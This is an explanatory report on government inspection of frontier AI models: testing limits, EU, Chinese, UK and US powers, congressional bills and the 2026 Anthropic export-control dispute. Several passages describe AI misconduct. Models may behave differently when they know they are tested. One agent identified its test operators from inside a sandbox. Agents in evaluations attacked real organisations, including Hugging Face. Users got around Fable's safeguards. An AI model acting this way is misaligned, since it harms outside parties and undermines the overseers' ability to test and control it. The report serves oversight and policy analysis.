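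The official tests missed this, but outsiders caught it by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. The engineers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. When regulators investigated, Volkswagen first blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American officials refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

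The US Environmental Protection Agency responded that month by announcing extra tests whose conditions it would not reveal to manufacturers. The European Union, which had already been preparing road tests, required them for new types of car from September 2017. Since September 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

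AI regulators can't copy all of this. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so a large enough fine could deter the next company. An AI model may learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, and the developer may be deceived too. UK AISI said awareness of the simulation was the main limitation of its supply-chain results. GPT-6 Astra might have attacked more often than it would in the real world because nothing seemed to be at stake, or less often because testers seemed to be watching.

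Simulations can also reveal more than their designers expect. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

A bad result is still useful because it shows that the model can behave that way in at least some conditions. A clean result is harder to trust, but inspectors can make it more convincing by basing tests on real incidents, as UK AISI did, by using white-box methods and by checking what the model does after release. Checking after release is the closest equivalent of a road test, and inspectors could do it by reviewing the alarms that a developer's own monitoring has raised during ordinary use. It can't fully replace simulation, because nobody can responsibly let a model attack a real hospital as a test.

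### Abilities that appear after the test

A model can gain abilities after inspection, and a newer version under the same name can perform better within weeks, as happened with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

The testers' budget can change a test's result considerably. UK AISI sometimes limits models to 2.5 million *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so that it can compare them with older models. It allowed up to 100 million in The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A test report therefore needs to state the budget, because a model that fails with a small one may still succeed for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

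The number of attempts matters too. If a model can break into a certain network 5 percent of the time, it has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, and the testers might conclude that it can't break in. An attacker who tried 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of getting in at least once. A typical Zero Energy run cost $168. At that price, 50 attempts would cost $8,400, which many criminals could afford.

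Inspectors can partly allow for this by testing with larger budgets than most users have, requiring extra safeguards before a model reaches the danger level, and testing again after major updates. These measures would help little if the developer had published the weights, because it could no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards to other people's copies.

### Harm that begins inside the company

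Harm can begin before a model's release, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face. Developers also let their own staff use new models before customers can, and those models may have access to valuable code and computing power.

OpenAI has accepted that internal use needs controls. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra says that after the attack, the company isolated such models more strictly, encrypted saved versions of them and began monitoring everything they do with tools. The monitoring can alert staff, who can stop the work. GPT-6 Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and OpenAI paused work that did not yet meet the new rules.

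These controls give an inspector specific things to examine, such as when monitoring began, which alarms went off and why staff let a particular run continue. This requires outside-the-box access, because questioning the finished model can't reveal whether somebody ignored an alarm months earlier. It also requires visits or reports during development, which fits the argument for regulating the company as well as each model.

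### Thirty days and too few testers

The 30-day window in the US government's voluntary framework is longer than testers have often had. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, which would fall in the longest category on their list.

Running the tests may take only a small part of that time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs would take about three weeks in sequence but a few days in parallel. Interpreting the results and investigating surprises takes longer. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI had limited time to study how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra and could not complete the part of the work in which the model acts on its own.

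The main difficulty is preparing the tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. Developers have the same problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of whether it could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two other flaws that were previously unknown.

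Thirty days can be enough for a tester that already has a difficult test ready, but not for one that must invent it after the model arrives. An authority would therefore need permanent staff to build tests between releases, and would need to let testers ask for more time when they find something they don't understand.

Hiring those staff is hard when companies pay far more. Private owners also hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Tech Policy Press. The cost of running the model is a smaller obstacle. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000, much less than the cost of the five months of skilled work that went into the range.

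The British results show that a government can recruit enough experts to do valuable work, at least in cybersecurity. The institute also shares some of its testing software publicly, so other governments don't have to build their own. State testers can also use secret intelligence, which companies can't get access to by offering higher salaries. But a good cybersecurity team can't judge biological risks, so success in cybersecurity doesn't show that a government has enough specialists in other fields.

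### Sharing a dangerous model

Giving more outsiders access to a model increases the risk that someone will leak or misuse it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several developers might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another.

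Casper and colleagues reply that the weights never have to leave the developer's computers. Inspectors could run white-box tests through a controlled connection that prevents them from copying the model. They could also develop a test on a mock version and have the developer run it on the real one, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, which hold secrets at least as sensitive. Nobody yet knows how to make a connection both secure and flexible enough for thorough white-box testing, so the secure room is more realistic for the deepest inspections.

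Inspectors may also pose less risk than the developer's own employees, since rival companies regularly try to hire AI researchers. But a government that collected every developer's models in one place would create an attractive target for foreign spies, which is a good reason to do the most sensitive work on the developers' premises.

Testing can also cause harm directly. In 2026, agents in a UK AISI cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. OpenAI explains that the institute had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. UK AISI disclosed the incident, later tightened its security, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Removing internet access protects outsiders but makes the test less like the attacks it is supposed to predict.

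## What powers do governments now have to inspect AI models?

UK AISI has run some of the most revealing tests of frontier models, but no law requires developers to give it access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model and order it off the European market, but it is still building the facilities to run its own tests. China requires companies to complete a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. In the United States, the federal government only invites developers to share their models, while some states require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

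The table shows the main powers in early December 2026.

| Government | Who must submit | What officials can demand | Can they stop a release? | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Makers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most powerful | Documents, answers and access to the model | Not beforehand, but they can restrict, withdraw or recall it | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher | Information requests since August 2026 |
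| China | Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion | A security assessment and details of algorithms and training data | Yes, by withholding registration | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | 346 services registered by March 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | Only what the developer agrees to | No | None | Tests by agreement |
| US federal government, under the June 2026 order | Nobody | Only what the developer agrees to | No | None | Officials have not named the participants |
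| California, SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | A published safety framework, incident reports and risk summaries | No | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework and incident reports | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### The European Union can act after release

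The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The developer must notify the Commission of such a model, but does not need permission to release it.

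If the Commission suspects a problem, it can respond with increasing severity, much as in the enforcement pyramid. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access, including to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine developers, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

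The Commission first used these powers less than a month after they took effect, starting with Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information dated 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

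The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests for information. By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many such incidents had happened, whether any had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments since. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

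Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission had not fined either company and confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The case would test how far the AI Act applies to a developer's internal work. The Act exempts some research and development before a product goes on sale, and the attacks began in internal tests. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure to do so. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU could have little power over the work that produced the most serious incidents of 2026, even if it has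 strong powers over finished models.

The Commission also has to learn how to use its powers. By May 2026, three months before those powers applied, it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos Preview without getting access to the model. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that UK AISI was then the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly.

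A developer now risks a fine if it refuses the Commission access for an Article 92 evaluation. But access is of limited use unless the Commission has the people and equipment to run difficult tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments so that it need not rely on developers' own results. Until these are ready, outside experts could do much of the testing.

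### China checks services before release

China comes closest to pre-market approval. Since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this rule covers most general chatbots. The company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the national office decides whether to register the service.

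Officials can also inspect a service after it launches. The company must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works, and must give the inspectors technical help. If a company refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked if those services break Chinese rules.

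A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks that at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers are acceptable. It also prepares questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. These tests do little to measure whether a model working by itself could break into a company network.

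The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so it has used its power much more widely than the European Commission. The number does not show how many applications the agency rejected or whether its review made the services safer. These rules do not apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so an attack during an internal test might fall outside them.

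China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release. It is much weaker evidence that a government can find catastrophic risks this way, because the review was designed mainly for a different purpose. The review also gives officials control over what chatbots tell the public, a power that critics of AI licensing fear.

### Britain depends on agreement

Britain has no equivalent of Article 92 of the EU's Act. UK AISI is part of a government department, but developers decide whether and when to give it a model and how much to reveal. The institute can publish worrying results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, but it cannot order a developer to delay a release. In its 2024 election manifesto, the governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not yet enacted them.

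Other British regulators have compulsory powers that could apply to part of an AI company's work. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand information about how a company uses personal data and fine it for breaking the law. But these powers would not give UK AISI a right to run a cyber range.

The voluntary approach has worked better than its legal weakness might suggest. UK AISI got access to Mythos Preview when the Commission could not, probably because the institute already had skilled testers and a record of working with developers. A company may also be more open with a tester that can help it find faults but cannot punish it for them. The arrangement is least reliable when a test is likely to embarrass the developer or delay a valuable product, because the developer then has the most reason to refuse.

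### What President Trump's June order set up

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary four-step system for models with advanced hacking abilities.

1. Officials develop a secret set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
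2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

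The order does not require developers to take any of these steps. Section 3(c) also bars officials from using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Congress could still create such a requirement in a new law.

The 30-day period is a maximum, so a developer that offers a week of access is still within the terms of the order. The period ends when the developer plans to share the model with trusted partners, which may be some time before it goes on sale. The government could therefore have longer than 30 days before the public gets the model, though the order does not guarantee this.

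An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. BGR is a lobbying firm, and its account does not show how much this pressure affected the final number. The change matters for testers because UK AISI needed five months just to build its hardest cyber range.

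The order is also narrower than the public debate about AI safety. Its secret tests measure hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The order does not direct officials to inspect a developer's security, read its records or question its staff, although a developer could volunteer this information.

### The framework that nobody outside has read

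Officials finished the framework at the start of August, by the order's deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government was inviting developers to take part and that talks about next steps had begun. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework.

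Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that it would cover only the most advanced American models. In late August, however, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The official did not say which companies were taking part.

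The secrecy has a reasonable purpose, because publishing the tests could help developers train for them and show attackers what American agencies consider possible. Semafor's columnist added that the framework's real value might be giving the government early notice of new abilities, some of which it would want to keep secret for defence or its own cyber operations.

A government can keep its test questions secret and still publish which kinds of model it covers, how many it has tested, how long the tests took and what happens after a bad result. Without this information, the public cannot tell whether a developer took part. A company could say that the government had tested its model without revealing that the testers had only a few days or found serious problems.

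Secrecy can also cause problems for developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the secret threshold, and that nobody outside government could comment on the criteria. A foreign company may be especially reluctant to give a model to an American spy agency. The order provides for confidentiality and trade secret protection but gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, so developers would have to rely on separate agreements or other laws.

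A voluntary system can become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray warns that a widely used framework may become a standard that courts, customers or investors expect every careful company to meet. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) similarly says the White House Accord could affect expectations even for companies that did not sign it. Under the negligence rule, for example, an injured person might argue that a developer was careless because it skipped a government test that its main competitors took.

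This effect would reward cooperation without a new law, but it would be uncertain. A court would probably want to know what the test involved, and a secret framework makes that harder to show. The effect would also apply only after harm had happened.

The government has published some guidance on accidents during testing. In October, CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They advise developers to shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that agents are under control before work resumes, and notify the government. These steps respond directly to the summer's attacks, but a developer that ignores them faces no penalty under the guidance. (The government had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

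### Using laws that already exist

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike the June framework, the FTC can compel a company to answer. It can demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

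Such an inquiry can turn some voluntary promises into legal risks. Suppose a developer tells customers that it monitors every agent around the clock but switches the monitoring off at night. Even if no AI safety law requires night-time monitoring, the false claim could be deceptive. The FTC's investigators could ask for the monitoring records, which outsiders scoring the company's public promises would never see.

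The FTC has no general power to approve an AI model before release. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. Its inquiry is therefore more useful for checking a company's claims than for deciding whether a new model is safe. Other existing laws can have a more immediate effect. In June, for example, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

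### Three states follow "trust but verify"

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

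Developers have 15 days to tell the office about a critical safety incident. If they learn of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

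*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the idea behind SB 53. Developers know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices. In return, they must disclose their evidence, and public bodies can check their claims. The report argues that this avoids both locking in technical rules too early and waiting to act until a disaster has shown which rules were necessary.

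SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation, because a developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks the law. But California's officials can't reject a framework as too lax, and the law doesn't give them the right to test a model before release.

This makes the "verify" half of the design weaker than the "trust" half. California can learn what a company noticed from incident reports, and may learn what it ignored from employees, but neither replaces a direct examination. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. Its contributors know the subject well, though some have a stake in how the law works. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works for the state office that receives the incident reports.

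The attack on Hugging Face may fall outside SB 53's definition of an incident. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt in the attack. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation meant to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer's lawyers could argue that a break-in during a hacking test meets none of these conditions.

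New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach but gives developers less time to report safety incidents. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have had to register since November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

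Illinois passed SB 315, another framework that Carnegie's researchers describe as inspired by SB 53. It goes further than SB 53 by requiring outside audits. Auditors could look at evidence that a company did not choose to publish. How much they would add depends on who selects them and who receives their findings, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

State fines are small for the companies they are meant to influence. A developer with annual sales of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than 15 minutes of its sales, while the EU's maximum equals almost 11 days. But the state's attorney general could bring a case over several violations, and publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

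### Three different bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal powers, but they disagree about who should check the models and when. The table compares the three main bills.

| Bill | What it would require | Who would check | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Risk plans, published information, incident reports and audits | Independent verification organisations | Mainly disclosure and audit duties |
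| American AI Security Act | Government review before first release and after major changes | The NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | A working way to stop or slow an AI system | The Department of Homeland Security | Orders to slow down or shut down after an incident |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would impose duties similar to those in the state laws and add reviews by outside organisations. Ripon Advance reports that the requirements would vary with the size of the developer (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

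The bill grew out of a broader draft from June, which gave more detail about how audits might work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines would have been up to $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum for a violation lasting a month would have been about 30 times California's maximum for a single violation. CAISI would have overseen the system, with $300 million over three years.

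Full access would let auditors examine much of what a published safety framework leaves out, but they would still mainly be checking whether the developer follows its own plan.

The American AI Security Act would put officials in charge of the review. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. A developer would have to give the NSA its model, along with information about training, safety tests and plans for release. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider set of dangers than the June order covers.

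Under the bill, the NSA would have 30 days to inspect a model, which it could extend by another 30. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if officials missed their deadline. If the NSA had too few testers, models could therefore be released before it finished inspecting them. The American drug law of 1938 worked in a similar way and carried the same risk.

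A full 60-day review would take longer than OpenAI needed to replace the model it shelved in September. The bill would also require another review after a "substantial" modification, so officials would have to decide which updates qualify.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That doesn't show that the NSA has enough biologists, or that an intelligence agency should make the final decision about a commercial product.

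The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems after release. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For the imaginary developer above, the larger fine would equal a fifth of daily sales.

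Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not cover a similar attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, using a model the company had not released.

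The bill could also leave out new models. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where an operator offers the system to others, that operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If officials count revenue separately for each model, a powerful new model might fall outside the bill for months after its release.

The bills could complement each other. The NSA might examine a model before release, auditors could check the company throughout the year, and Homeland Security could step in after an accident. A developer would then answer to three authorities, so Congress would have to prevent duplicate tests and decide which one had the final say.

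### What January 2027 could change

At the start of December, all three bills were still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Any bill that does not become law before the term ends will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

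The FRONTIER Act is likely to return in a different form. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not yet published new bill text.

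Democrats will control both chambers from January. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership, which should help him get his bill to a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans to vote with them.

The president could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans would have to join them. President Trump declined to create a licensing system in his own order, so mandatory NSA review seems unlikely to become law unless he agrees to it or Republican opinion changes substantially.

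As committee chairs, Democrats will be able to subpoena documents and witnesses from AI companies without a new law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how these companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could use its subpoena power to find out when a developer first learned of an attack, who approved the test that led to it, and what the developer's executives told the government. However, the committee could not order the developer to hold back its next model.

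## Can governments misuse the power to inspect?

Officials with the power to stop dangerous models can also use it to stop a harmless model because its maker has offended the government. The United States had an early dispute over this risk in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic three days after the company released two new models.

### Eighteen days in June

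Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The company had refused to sell its models to the Pentagon without limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

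On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

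Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards, according to unnamed officials cited in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). On 12 June, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow but did not persuade them.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

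On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four undertakings:

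- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would report serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help to write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that when Lutnick lifted the controls by letter, he reserved the right to bring them back if Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments were therefore much less voluntary than the ones companies had given the White House in 2023.

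### What officials stated and what Anthropic inferred

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might get the models. He did not describe a fault in either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company had found a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and it called the order a misunderstanding.

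Officials gave their reasons to the press and on social media instead. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A source close to Anthropic said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had given no details in the first call and had only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything.

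The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Fox Business, officials believed it gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic later said the bypass had exposed some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. The company reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

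Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to downplay the problem, and the government has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI, the department's testing body, does such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say whether CAISI already held that view of the old safeguards when Lutnick sent the order.

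### Officials choose OpenAI's first customers

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The next day, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies after the government approved each one. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman told staff this approval would work "on a customer by customer basis".

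Altman accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The request may have delayed the release only slightly, since the company was planning two more weeks of its own tests before the launch anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials' power to choose which customers get a model early may matter more than their power to delay its release. If a bank gets a powerful model two weeks before its rivals, it can fix its own software first and perhaps win business from them. Officials could give that advantage to political allies. Developers could also give it to their biggest customers if the choice were theirs. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that developers often included major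 business customers when they chose. A published rule would be fairer than either approach, such as one giving early access to any company that runs a power grid, a hospital or widely used software.

The same article, which reproduces CNBC's reporting, quotes a White House official denying that the government approves releases. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA.

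### Pressure without clear legal authority

The Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it needs an export licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never used one to keep a product from all foreigners worldwide.

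Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but contestable. Export law can control a model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. They send questions to a model on the company's computers, and export law has not traditionally treated such remote use as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not. The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers.

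OpenAI received only a request, which needs no legal authority. But the request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and both companies had filed confidentially to go public, so neither wanted an open fight with the government. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the June order. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line (Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

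The Cato Institute calls it *jawboning* when officials threaten penalties to get an agreement that they present as voluntary. The enforcement pyramid also relies on threats, but it starts from a known rule. A company can therefore tell when it has complied, unlike a developer that must "cooperate" with officials.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Several facts support the suspicion that the order was political punishment. Senior officials had attacked Anthropic for months. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

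There is also evidence for a less sinister explanation. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that stood to lose money if the company suffered, although CEPA, a think tank, points out that Amazon is also a competitor. The government restricted OpenAI too, within two weeks, and it ended the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly, as Sacks had said it hoped to (InfoQ (2026)). Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, said the company had written the legal case against itself "and called it a brand".

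No one can determine the officials' motive from the public record, and that is a serious fault in the process. If the officials had published a standard and shown that Fable failed it, their opinion of Anthropic would matter much less. The R Street Institute, another think tank, adds that later administrations can now use the same tool against any company that becomes inconvenient.

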